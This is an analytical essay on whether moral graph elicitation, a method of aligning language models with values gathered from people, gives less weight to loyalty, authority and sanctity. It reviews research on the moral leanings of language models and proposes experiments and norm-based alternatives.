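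As of April 2026, the most popular posts in the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter show no sign of a second run with human participants, and the more recent ones are mostly about markets, institutions and the character of AI models. Without another published run, the evidence about participants comes from one sample of Americans and three questions. Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the interview works in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. India would be a useful addition, because people there might tell the chatbot more about duties they find satisfying.

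## Can a binding value be defended when people judge which value is wiser?

Even if a values card preserves someone's loyalty, respect for authority or sense of sanctity, its ranking still depends on how participants vote on the transition stories. A card that never wins a comparison stays at the bottom of the ranking.

A value's low rank could affect how a model behaves. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to train a model on a moral graph. Developers could look up the highest-ranked value for a context and rate the model's answers by how well they follow it. Or they could generate an answer for every value that applies and train the model to prefer answers based on higher-ranked values. The second method would use answers based on lower-ranked values as examples of worse answers.

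### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as wiser than an old one if a person who adopts it no longer needs the old one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain, or balance it with other values. The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls such a value more comprehensive.

The definition only requires people to recognise that a particular move is an improvement. It doesn't rest on an ultimate principle, such as maximising happiness, so a religious participant can vote without accepting a secular theory of ethics.

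People can judge a binding value to be wiser when it clarifies what someone already wanted. A woman might choose her friends for their lively conversation, then fall ill and find that most of them drift away, while a rather dull one keeps visiting. She realises that she had always wanted friends who stay, and she tries to become that sort of friend herself. Most readers would probably agree that she became wiser by coming to value loyalty.

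People can judge authority wiser in the same way. An apprentice carpenter argues with every instruction until he ruins an expensive piece of oak, and then learns to follow his master first and ask why later. Readers could see this as a gain in wisdom even though he now obeys without being persuaded. But they would see it that way because obedience makes him a better carpenter, which they want for him whatever they think of authority.

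A winning story is harder to write for Miriam, who keeps the Sabbath because God commands it. In one possible story, a man keeps the Sabbath because he wants a day of rest. When he retires, he no longer needs a day off, but he still can't bring himself to work on Saturdays, and he realises that he was keeping the day for God. Miriam would think he had come to understand what had mattered all along, but a reader who doesn't believe in God might think he had only found a new reason for an old habit. So the vote depends on whether readers recognise the good that the value serves.

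Some values don't lose to each other because they aren't comparable. In the parenting scenario, participants judged neither Igniting Curiosity nor a card about a healthy family environment wiser than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that moving between them would be a shift in focus, since each is important in its own way. A believer could say the same about obeying God and getting enough rest. Obedience would then not lose to rest, but it would rise in the ranking only if people judged it wiser than some other value.

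### Values that people refuse to trade off

Balancing is a bigger problem for a protected value, which its holder refuses to trade off against other goods. The man who refuses pork because his religion forbids it holds such a value. Another participant might have a card about being a gracious guest, which involves weighing religious diets against the host's feelings and eating what is served if refusing would hurt someone. Many voters will see this as a wiser version of his value. By the definition it isn't wiser for him, because he still needs the prohibition at the dinners where following the new card would mean eating pork.

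The definition concerns one person's needs, but a majority vote decides whether there is an arrow. Voters who never needed the prohibition themselves can agree that the man in the story no longer needs it.

His value could still win by balancing if the winning card kept the prohibition fixed and fitted other concerns around it. For example, a card about refusing food warmly, with "WAYS to honour my host apart from eating", would improve on a rule that guests must always accept what they are offered. But he can't accept a card that leaves open how much weight the prohibition gets.

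In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) suggest that protected values, which people refuse to trade off, come from rules about what a person may do rather than from views about which outcomes are best. In a series of questionnaires, they found that people who held such values also tended to think a small violation was as bad as a large one. These people tended to care about their own part in a violation, not only about how many violations happened overall, and to get angry at the idea of a trade-off. Balancing usually depends on how much of each good is at stake, so people who think the amount doesn't matter will see balancing as irrelevant.

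The participant with the Religious Adherence card reasoned a little like this when she refused to encourage people to follow other religions. She objected to taking part in what she regarded as a lie and never mentioned how much good or harm it might do.

People can take offence at someone for merely considering a trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants judged him more harshly if he had thought about it for a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he instead had to choose which of two sick boys to save, participants thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock and colleagues call the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and the choice between two lives a tragic one.

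If voters react to the stories in the same way, some will see a character who learns to weigh a sacred duty against convenience as corrupted, but might admire one who struggles between two sacred duties. Whether a believer can accept a balancing value therefore depends on what it balances. A believer may see a taboo trade-off in a card about weighing the sanctity of life against the girl's education, but a tragic trade-off if the card is about weighing it against a danger to her own life.

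Protected values aren't always binding values. Baron and Spranca's questions covered abortion, but also driving species to extinction and fishing in ways that kill dolphins painfully. A participant who would never accept cruelty to animals has the same difficulty balancing that value against others as the man who refuses pork.

Religious people may still have more protected values than others. Piazza and Landy (2013), in *Lean not on your own understanding*, cite research showing that religious people are much more resistant to utilitarian thinking, which judges actions by their overall consequences. They propose that a belief in inviolable divine commands helps explain this, and they developed a 20-item scale to measure how far people think morality rests on divine authority. People who hold this belief will often treat binding values as protected, but they will do the same with other values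 they think God commands, such as feeding the hungry.

People may also exaggerate how absolute their values are. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that many people treated their values as less absolute after thinking about possible counterexamples, or when a violation was very small or unlikely. This supports the idea that people can learn to balance values they had called untouchable. But those who still refuse to do so may also have thought it through.

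### The discipline story in reverse

Only one of the study's transition stories appears in full in the paper, and its narrator moves from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity. Discipline is only loosely a binding value. Self-control belongs to sanctity and obedience belongs to authority, but the Inspiring Discipline card is mainly about achievement. The story is still useful for finding out how much the vote depends on how a story presents the two values.

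The Inspiring Discipline card doesn't recommend the kind of routines that exhaust the narrator early in the story, before astronomy is introduced. The card does include a sense of achievement, but in the story that achievement comes from curiosity.

The same steps can produce a story in the other direction:

| Step | Published story | Reversed story |
|---|---|---|
| What both values are really about | Achievement and personal growth | Achievement and personal growth |
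| What the narrator comes to understand | Curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone | Discipline can take growth further than curiosity alone |
| How an attentional policy changes | Strategies for discipline give way to guiding people towards their passions | Guiding people towards their passions gives way to helping them continue when a passion gets difficult |
| What goes wrong under the old value | The narrator is exhausted and uninspired | The narrator gives up one hobby after another |

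The finished story might go like this:

> I used to believe that curiosity was the key to success. I followed whatever excited me, first astronomy, then the guitar, then Italian, and lost interest in each when it got difficult. Then a friend who plays the violin told me she practises scales every morning, whether she feels like it or not. I went back to astronomy and did half an hour of maths every evening. Some evenings were dull, but by spring I could calculate the orbit of a planet, and I had more questions than ever. I had always wanted to achieve something, and I had been missing the discipline to do it.

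This is about as plausible as the original, and it arguably fits the parenting scenario better. The 10-year-old already spends all his time on something that interests him, and his parent is worried about the homework, which doesn't interest him. The published story is about an adult with a free evening. A parent could agree that the narrator became wiser and still think a child needs some discipline for long division.

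The reversed story shows that a majority who say yes to one story may be responding to a sensible account of personal growth, whichever value comes last. It doesn't show that discipline is wiser. Showing each story to a different random group would test whether participants favour curiosity or accept any sensible story. If 80% said yes to the published story and 30% to the reversed one, participants would be favouring curiosity. If 80% said yes to both, the direction of the arrow would depend on which story GPT-4 wrote.

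Klingefjord and colleagues don't mention showing participants stories in both directions between two values. The Meaning Alignment Institute says it dropped two "bidirectional edges" because people disagreed about which value was wiser. Some pairs may have had a story in each direction, or readers of a single story may have disagreed, since the institute says participants could answer that a move was a decrease in wisdom. (The paper lists only yes, no and not sure.) Neither account gives separate results for stories in opposite directions. The project has published its code and data, so other researchers can check how often the system generated stories in both directions.

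The institute recognises the general problem when it discusses whether a superintelligent AI could add to the graph. It says this would be safe only if the AI couldn't write moral reasoning that "sounds good" for any transition it chose. But the problem can arise without superintelligence, as the reversed story shows.

### From religious adherence to personal conscience

The other published case is closer to a binding value. The Religious Adherence card is in a part of the graph about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues don't publish the story or the votes behind this result, so it isn't clear how participants got from one value to the other.

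For some believers, this fits the definition of an upgrade. They think that following religious rules without conviction is hollow, and that the purpose of the rules was a personal relationship with God. Someone with a living faith may no longer need a card about adherence, because she keeps the rules anyway.

Other believers would still need the old card when their conscience and their religion disagree. Suppose the girl's church teaches that abortion is wrong, and after much prayer she believes it is right for her. Under the old card, Religious Adherence, ChatGPT would help her follow her religious beliefs, including what she accepts as binding from her church. Under the winning card, her conscience counts separately from her church's teaching. Catholic teaching tries to reconcile the two by telling people to follow their conscience but also to form it by the teaching of the Church, and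 a card that mentions only conscience leaves out the second part.

The title of Piazza and Landy's paper comes from a verse in the Book of Proverbs about trusting in God rather than leaning on one's own understanding. Someone who lives by that verse could see a move towards personal conscience as a loss of wisdom.

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the change as an advantage. They say winning values "tend to further decrease ideological motivations" and that the vote protects the graph from rhetoric and beliefs held under social pressure. They give only this example, and a lower ideology rating can again mean that an obligation has disappeared.

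The institute describes another set of comparisons from the study, about how ChatGPT should present different viewpoints. Participants thought it was better to help people find human mentors, or explore options with them, than to give them a bulleted list. They thought it was better still to help people think critically about the various perspectives and apply their own critiques. The method turns a rule about obeying a religious leader into the value of finding wise mentors, which participants ranked above the bulleted list but below independent thinking.

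A value related to authority can win a comparison. But in the examples about discipline, religion and viewpoints, the value at the top relies more on the individual's own interest, conscience or judgment than the one it replaced. An example from the abortion scenario doesn't fit this pattern, because both values rely on the person's own judgment. Participants thought it better to help a confused person engage with their confusion than to help them just follow their intuition. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they can't show how common the pattern is across 100 arrows. Coders could measure this by rating the values at both ends of every arrow without knowing which one won.

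### When people can't explain what is wrong

A sanctity value may also be judged less wise because its holder has trouble explaining it. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), in an unpublished study called *Moral Dumbfounding*, interviewed a small group of university students about several stories, including one about sex between an adult brother and sister. The siblings use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer argued against every reason the students gave. Many dropped one reason after another and still insisted that the act was wrong, sometimes adding that they couldn't say why. They had less trouble giving reasons for their judgments about a dilemma in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife.

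Haidt and his colleagues call this moral dumbfounding, and take it as evidence that people judge by intuition and find reasons afterwards. If they are right, people who care about sanctity could find the chatbot's questions particularly hard. When asked what good thing a rule makes possible, they might give whatever reason comes to mind, and that reason would go on the card. GPT-4 would build its stories from the card, and a story that answers a weak reason could lead people to judge another value wiser, even if the original value never depended on that reason.

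Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, dispute the finding. They found that most people didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings came to no harm. Others thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. When they counted both of these as reasons, almost nobody condemned the siblings without a reason.

Their result doesn't make sanctity much easier to record on a card. If someone objects to incest because it will damage the family, the chatbot can record her objection, but as a concern about harm rather than sanctity. If she objects because it violates a moral norm, Royzman's account counts that as a reason, but the chatbot is supposed to look for another reason beneath it, so it keeps asking.

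McHugh and colleagues (2020) continued the dispute in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, arguing that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't prove that your judgment depends on it. When they counted a reason only if people had both endorsed it and brought it up themselves, dumbfounding reappeared. The interview also has to rely on what people bring up themselves, so the stricter test is more relevant to it.

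Voting is easier than the interview in one respect, because a participant who feels that the person in a story has become worse can answer no without saying why, and nobody argues with her. However, she has to answer right after reading a case for the other value, and she isn't shown one for hers. A religious participant may be better prepared, because she has already learned from her tradition how to say what is wrong, but calling something a sin will persuade only voters who share her idea of sin.

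### What did 89% of participants agree to?

The best-known evidence that losing participants accepted the outcome is a figure of 89%, which is separate from the 89.1% who felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in three ways:

| Part of the paper | What 89% of participants are said to have done |
|---|---|
| Results | Agreed that their own value ended up in a fair position in the moral graph |
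| Abstract | Thought the final moral graph was fair, even if their value wasn't voted the wisest |
| Appendix on ideology | Endorsed the winning, wiser value ahead of their own |

There was probably only one question, because the results section describes it in the most detail and the appendix cites that section for its figure. Each participant saw their own value next to two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They then said whether their value's position was fair.

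That isn't a judgment on the whole graph, because participants saw only three of its 85 values. Nor does it show that they endorsed the winning value, since people who lose an election often accept that the count was fair without thinking the better candidate won. A participant might also have been pleased that her card ranked above another one. The neighbour she saw may not have been the value at the top of her part of the graph, such as "Faith-anchored personal growth".

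Klingefjord and colleagues conclude in the appendix that most people who began with an ideological answer were impressed by the winning value in their branch. That would be strong evidence that religious participants accepted the move towards conscience, but the paper gives no separate figure for people with ideological answers. If all 500 participants answered, about 55 didn't agree that their position was fair, and the paper doesn't report their values.

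The stronger reading of the figure also supports other parts of the argument. Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others considered wiser than theirs, and take this as a sign that people could check the moral reasoning of a more capable AI. PageRank relies on the assumption that wisdom judgments can build on one another, and they cite the same results as support for this, at least for one step. A question about fairness supports both claims only weakly. A clearer question would be "Would you rather ChatGPT followed this card than yours?"

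### How contested were the arrows?

Klingefjord and colleagues give several replies to the worry that the vote overrides people with binding values. Participants could always answer no when asked whether one value was wiser than another. Few arrows were contested, and the institute dropped only 2 of the 71 that had enough votes to consider. About 4% of the time, a conflict was real and no balancing value resolved it, so they left it out of the graph. In those cases the graph contains no recommendation, and the model can use its discretion.

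The system also chose stories about values similar to each participant's own, so the people who voted on religious values were probably more religious than the sample as a whole. That makes it less likely that a secular majority simply outvoted religious participants. The institute reports many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat started with different values and agreed that a third was wiser than either. Three quarters of participants, including a large majority of Republicans, said they gained respect for the others.

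These are strong replies, particularly the agreement between the parties. The low number of contested arrows is less reassuring, because the system only asked about pairs in which GPT-4 rated one value as plausibly a wiser version of the other. Each arrow also had few votes. The 500 participants read three stories each, so they gave at most 1,500 answers, an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows. If a fifth of 15 voters had a protected value at stake, that would be three people.

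Those three people might not be counted as opponents, either. The institute discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. Someone who thinks obedience and conscience are different things would instead choose "unrelated or parallel", one of the institute's four options. That answer makes the responses more varied, which can also get an arrow discarded, but the institute doesn't say how much variation it allows.

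Finally, the design can treat a firm conviction as a bid for power. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Edelman and Klingefjord write that the final step assumes people can find and agree on a balance in which everybody wins. They expect participants who are protecting their group's interests to claim that their own value is more comprehensive. If two groups do this, the arrows will form a cycle, and Edelman and Klingefjord propose removing those arrows and erasing the related votes. But two groups with sincere and incompatible protected values would produce the same cycle. The 500-person study produced one small cycle, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored its arrows when they ranked the values. They don't report which values it contained.

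## Does the language model add a tilt of its own?

Moral graph elicitation weakens binding values partly because of its format. A values card has no obvious place for a duty to obey, so a human interviewer would also have trouble recording one. But in the 2024 study, GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the transition stories. If it gives care and fairness more weight than most people do, it could have weakened binding concerns that another interviewer would have kept. Developers could fix that by changing the model, but they would have to redesign the method to fix the format.

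### Where a model could weaken binding values

The method gives a language model four tasks. Klingefjord and colleagues don't name the model that merged similar cards, but it was probably GPT-4 too. These invented examples show how a tilt towards care and fairness could affect each task:

| Task | What the model might do | How the participant can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | A participant says the girl owes her parents the truth, and that they would look after her. The model asks only about being looked after. | Bring up the duty again |
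| Writing the card | The participant mentioned both, but the card lists only "PEOPLE who will support her". | Ask for a change |
| Merging cards | The model treats a card about obeying elders as a duplicate of one about learning from them. | Say that the existing card fits badly |
| Writing stories | The model writes about someone who moves from duty to compassion, and never the reverse. | Answer no |

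Participants have less control over the later tasks than over the interview, where they can always return to something the chatbot ignored. When the system merges their card with an existing one, they see the existing one first, so they can't compare it with the card based on their own interview. They can reject a story they read but can't ask for one in the other direction.

Klingefjord and colleagues write, "An obvious drawback with our method is its susceptibility to model bias." They discuss this bias only for the stories, and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest eventually using real stories from participants' conversations instead, which would help with the last task but not the other three.

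The one published interview doesn't clearly show a tilt towards care, since the card left out the baby's pain as well as the sanctity of life.

### Which moral foundations do models express?

The early evidence instead suggested a conservative tilt. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They asked each question 50 times and used the most common answer. To measure how closely a model matched various groups of people, they added up the differences between its five foundation scores and each group's average scores. Most of the models were closest to a conservative group.

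Here are the totals for the two largest versions of GPT-3, compared with American college students:

| Model | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci2 | 4.83 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
| DaVinci3 | 3.87 | 2.62 | 2.90 |

A close match with conservatives is weak evidence of conservative values. DaVinci2 still rated care and fairness highest and authority lowest, but its scores were fairly even. American conservatives' ratings are also fairly even, so a model that rates almost everything as moderately important will resemble them. The closest match also depends on the comparison group, and when the models were compared with American students, three of the five were closest to the moderates.

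DaVinci3 was closer to liberals than DaVinci2 was, and further from conservatives. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that this is because OpenAI trained DaVinci3 on human feedback. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) reports a similar change for religion. The original davinci model matched the opinions of Protestants better than those of atheists (0.787 against 0.759, where 1 is a perfect match), while the later text-davinci-003 matched atheists better (0.713 against 0.694). These gaps are small, and the versions differed in more than one way, so feedback training is only a plausible explanation.

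*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested 21 more recent models, including GPT-4-Turbo, on 116 one-sentence scenarios. In one, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from 2015.

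On average, the models rated violations of care and fairness as more severe than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less severe. The difference was largest for loyalty violations, which OpenAI's models rated as especially mild. More capable models from the same company were usually further from the human ratings, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI tended to be closer.

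Kirgis calls these results preliminary because he had few scenarios per foundation and only one human sample. He also can't tell which stage of training produced the differences. The loyalty result may partly reflect developers training models to be honest, since loyalty often conflicts with telling the truth. If so, a model might criticize an employee who covers for a colleague but not a son who visits his mother's grave.

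The two studies disagree about which way models lean, but they also used different models, tests and comparison groups. Kirgis's result is the better guide to the 2024 study, because his sample includes a model closely related to the one that conducted the interviews. A new study would probably use a more recent model than any he tested, so someone would have to measure that model's ratings too.

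People also score lower on the binding foundations than on care and fairness, so a model's scores need to be compared with theirs. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a baseline of 1,282 Norwegians, whose scores on the binding foundations were 5 to 7 points lower on a scale from 6 to 36. A model with the same gap would have no tilt relative to them.

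### Do these scores predict how a model conducts an interview?

The best evidence that the scores matter for other tasks is an experiment in which Abdulhai and colleagues asked GPT-3 to donate to charity. They first gave it a sentence chosen because it raised the model's score on one foundation. With "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", which raised loyalty, the model offered $145 on average. It offered $88 with "You do not like to cause harm" and $93 with no such sentence.

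This shows that a sentence which changes a model's questionnaire scores can also change what it does. But the sentence could affect the scores and the behaviour separately, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's ordinary scores predict its behaviour. The results are also hard to interpret because telling the model it was politically conservative reduced its average offer to $24, even though conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty and the loyalty sentence had raised the offer.

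Kirgis has evidence from a task closer to writing a card, although the models were explaining their own judgments rather than recording someone else's. He measured the moral language in the models' explanations of their ratings, and it differed between companies in a similar way to the ratings. Models from xAI, for example, used less language about care and fairness than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

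Other research gives reasons for doubt. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models' abstract principles can differ from their judgments about specific cases, and that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person they are talking to. Such a model might use more religious language with a devout participant, whatever its scores. Similarly, *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when researchers assigned three models different cultural identities, the models' scores for loyalty, authority and purity varied with the identity more clearly than their scores for the individualizing foundations did.

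Models' scores also vary with the language of the questionnaire. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to test the same models in six languages. In English, they scored lower on loyalty and authority than on care, and in Hindi their sanctity scores rose relative to the other foundations. The paper treats the questionnaire as a supplementary check, not as direct evidence of a model's moral outlook.

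These findings make a tilt in the interviews plausible, but they don't show whether there was one or how large it was, because neither Abdulhai and colleagues nor Kirgis used a model to interview people.

### What happens when a model rewrites people's words?

Rewriting is closer to what the chatbot does with an interview. Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Keepers*, used Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They trained software to guess from the posts whether each person scored high or low on each foundation. Then they had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini rewrite the posts and tested the software on the new versions.

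Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting posts with language models more often made guesses about the writers' personal traits less accurate than more accurate. The exception was care, which became easier to detect. They suspect that this is a side effect of training on human feedback. People who cared about purity used more religious words in their original posts, and this association remained with every model and both rewriting instructions. An association between fairness and religious words disappeared after rewriting.

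The same study included speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. When rewriting led the software to misidentify a speaker's party, it more often mistook a Republican for a Democrat than the reverse. This doesn't necessarily show a liberal or secular tilt, because the speeches come from a collection that goes back to the 1870s, when the parties stood for very different things than they do now.

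Rewritten texts stay close in meaning to the originals by the usual measure, which compares their embeddings. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. But a high score can hide a change that is important to the author. For example, "She must obey her parents" is a command and "She should listen to her parents" is not, though both are about the same people and situation.

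In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found changes of this kind when they had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America perhaps wasn't ready. When asked only to correct the grammar, a version of Claude changed this to nearly the opposite, saying that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

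They also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy chatbot use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use it, so those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more. But if the chatbot caused the difference, a similar effect in an interview could turn "she must not have an abortion" into a card about considering her faith.

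None of these studies tested whether models soften religious or traditional arguments in particular, since they covered money, self-driving cars and Facebook posts on any subject. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) does concern religion, but it tested the advice models give. The researchers asked commercial models about converting from one religion to another, then swapped the two religions. The models were consistently more positive about some conversions than about the reverse. The researchers don't call this bias, since religions differ in how they treat converts and what they require of them.

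Merging could also put uncommon views of any kind at a disadvantage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time about tariffs or about how AI is changing people's lives. Every model represented people who considered their opinion a minority view less well than it represented everyone else. Someone who thinks the girl must obey her priest could be poorly represented just because few others produced a similar card.

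### How to separate the model from the format

An experiment could separate the two causes by changing the interviewer and the format independently. Each participant would complete four typed interviews, about four different scenarios:

| | Values only | Values and norms |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | Looks for the value beneath a rule | Can also record the rule |
| Model interviewer | Looks for the value beneath a rule | Can also record the rule |

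Researchers would randomise the order of the interviews and the scenario used in each, and wouldn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. They would use several models, including some whose ratings were close to people's in Kirgis's study and some whose weren't. The human interviewers should vary in politics and religion, because a group of secular graduate students could have a tilt of its own.

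Before each interview, participants would write down everything they thought mattered in that scenario. Afterwards, coders who didn't know who had conducted the interview would check which of these concerns were still on the card. They could then compare how often each kind of concern remained. If 80% of the care and fairness concerns remained but only 50% of the binding ones, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

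People can approve a card that leaves something out, so asking whether participants liked their cards wouldn't be enough. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the Habermas Machine, a system in which a language model drafts a group statement, participants rate it and the model revises it. High ratings could mean that people reasoned their way to common ground or that the model found wording nobody minded.

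These invented gaps show what different explanations would predict:

| Explanation | Human, values only | Model, values only | Human, norms included | Model, norms included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The format causes the loss | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| The model causes the loss | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| The model causes it when looking beneath rules | 5 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither causes it | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

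The first row would suggest that the format causes the gap, because the gap is equally large for human and model interviewers and nearly disappears when they can record norms. In the third row, the format gives the model room to add its own tilt. An interviewer told to find something deeper than a rule has to decide what counts as deeper, and the models would decide this differently from the human interviewers.

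The last row could occur if binding concerns are harder to recognise in what people say. *MFTCXplain* (2025) cites evidence that people who place more value on care, fairness or purity use more words associated with that concern, but that this doesn't hold for authority or loyalty. Human and model interviewers could both miss authority and loyalty, even when the format allowed for them.

If the model does contribute, researchers could find out where by having a person write cards from the model's interviews and the model write cards from interviews conducted by people. If binding concerns disappeared only from the cards the model wrote, the cause would be its card writing rather than its questions. Researchers could also instruct the model to keep the participant's own moral language. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) tried this with news summaries, and readers thought the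 summaries better preserved the articles' moral framing.

Merging cards and writing stories need separate tests. For merging, people and models could judge the same pairs of cards, including pairs whose cards differ only in whether they require obedience. For the stories, people and models could each write about moving between the same two values, with one story for each direction. If readers moved from duty to conscience more readily after the model's stories than after the human ones, the model would be adding a tilt. If they moved just as readily after both, any tilt would come from the values themselves, the readers or the method's definition of wisdom.

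## Would collecting norms alongside values restore what is lost?

If an interviewer could record norms as well as values, people could state a duty as a duty. The developers of moral graph elicitation have moved in this direction. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Edelman and 32 co-authors posted in December 2025, calls for structured models of both values and norms, including social roles and commitments to other people. However, it doesn't yet offer a way to ask people about their norms, and some of its standards for judging norms could again put religious duties at a disadvantage.

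### What the developers now propose

The paper argues that preferences and plain text leave out too much. If a visitor sees a woman bow in greeting and records only that she prefers to bow, he misses that bowing is how people there show respect. The paper instead proposes a "thick model of value", which, like a grammar, limits what can count as a value or a norm without choosing which ones people should have.

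In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman separates norms from values by how people react when others do things differently. Someone learning to hire staff may be glad to pick up a wiser approach from a mentor, so that approach is a value. Someone who drives on the left in America is a problem for everyone else on the road, so driving on the right is a norm. By this test, the father who thinks both his sons should visit their mother's grave has a norm, even if he also finds the visits meaningful.

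*Full-Stack Alignment* suggests three things that could distinguish a norm from other rules: the relevant community practises or accepts it, it helps people cooperate in real life, or it comes from a legitimate process. Miriam's rule about the Sabbath easily meets the first condition. It may meet the second, because a shared day of rest can hold a community together, but that isn't why she keeps it. She would say it meets the third better than any law does, though a political theorist would probably disagree.

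The paper also insists that writing a norm down isn't enough. The way a system acquires the norm must depend on what the community actually does, so that passing trends and vague principles don't get in. People would therefore supply norms mostly through their behaviour, including what they punish, rather than by stating them in an interview. The paper leaves open how to turn norms that people have put into words into structured representations, which an interviewer would need to do with a claim like "Christians should keep God's law on life".

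The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Its account of the 500-person study hasn't changed much either. In its example, people start with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, on reflection, pay attention to trusted mentors and a personal relationship with faith and conscience. The paper presents this as a success, even though the biblical prohibition looks very much like a norm.

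### Learning rules by watching

The most developed model of norms that the paper draws on comes from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. They built a simulated world in which agents collect apples, have their own territory and share a river that gets polluted. A norm is a function that assigns 1 to behaviour that violates it and 0 to behaviour that complies. There are two kinds:

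- **A prohibition**, ⟨Prohib, Post⟩, consists of a set of actions and a result they mustn't have. For example, an agent mustn't move to a square that has apples on it and belongs to someone else.
- **An obligation**, ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩, consists of a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

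The second example, "On the anniversary of his mother's death, a son must visit her grave within a week", has the same form and attaches a duty to a role. It keeps the requirement that a values card tends to lose.

Agents treat a prohibition as a penalty to weigh against the reward for breaking it. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a prohibition exists, and would lose 5 points for breaking it. The expected loss is 4 points, so the agent will leave an apple worth 3 points but take one worth 6. The man who refuses pork doesn't think about his rule this way, although a large enough penalty would make an agent behave as he does.

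Obligations work differently. Once the river is dirty enough, a cleaner stops pursuing apples and plans only how to clean the river, considering the effort and any prohibitions it might break. This is close to Raz's exclusionary reason, because the cleaner no longer gives the apples any weight.

A newcomer to this world learns the norms by watching the other agents. It assumes that they share some set of norms and looks for behaviour that their own interests don't explain. In the simulations, norms survived even as new agents replaced the experienced ones.

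The same method would work less well on people who enjoy their duties, because the more they like what a norm requires, the less evidence their behavior gives that the norm exists. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a town has a rule against working on Saturdays. A typical resident would rest on 30% of Saturdays without the rule and 90% with it. Each resident the observer sees resting triples the odds of a rule, so three of them raise the probability to 75%. But if all three are like Daniel and would rest on 90% of Saturdays anyway, the probability stays at 10%.

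Ruth and Miriam pose the opposite problem. Both might give up something they would rather do on a Saturday, which is evidence of a rule, but an observer can't tell Ruth's fear of gossip from Miriam's devotion. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can have either kind of motive, complying because they are intrinsically motivated or because complying benefits them.

### Four other ways to start from norms

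In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on rules that members of the public had helped to choose. According to *C3AI* (2025), people proposed guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them, then the researchers grouped and rewrote the chosen guidelines as principles and fine-tuned a model on them. A participant can submit a duty without explaining what it is for, but the duty has to win votes, and the rewriting could soften it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, which disadvantages a duty that only a small religion recognises.

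*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of its role as an assistant, and should not simply follow one person's preferences or try to represent all human norms. On this view, loyalty and obedience apply first to the assistant, which might owe its user confidentiality. The user's own duties matter because a good assistant takes them into account.

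In the third approach, the role that matters is the person's own. *Full-Stack Alignment* cites *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) for the idea that people may decide what to do by asking what is appropriate for someone in their social role. This suits duties that come with a position, since a son or a parishioner can ask what is appropriate without first working out what he finds meaningful.

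In *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues against extracting values from people's heads and putting them into a model. She wants models that can join a particular community and learn how it decides what is acceptable, by seeing what its members punish and working out whose judgment they treat as final. She includes religious communities, where the final judgment might belong to a rabbi, an imam or the Pope.

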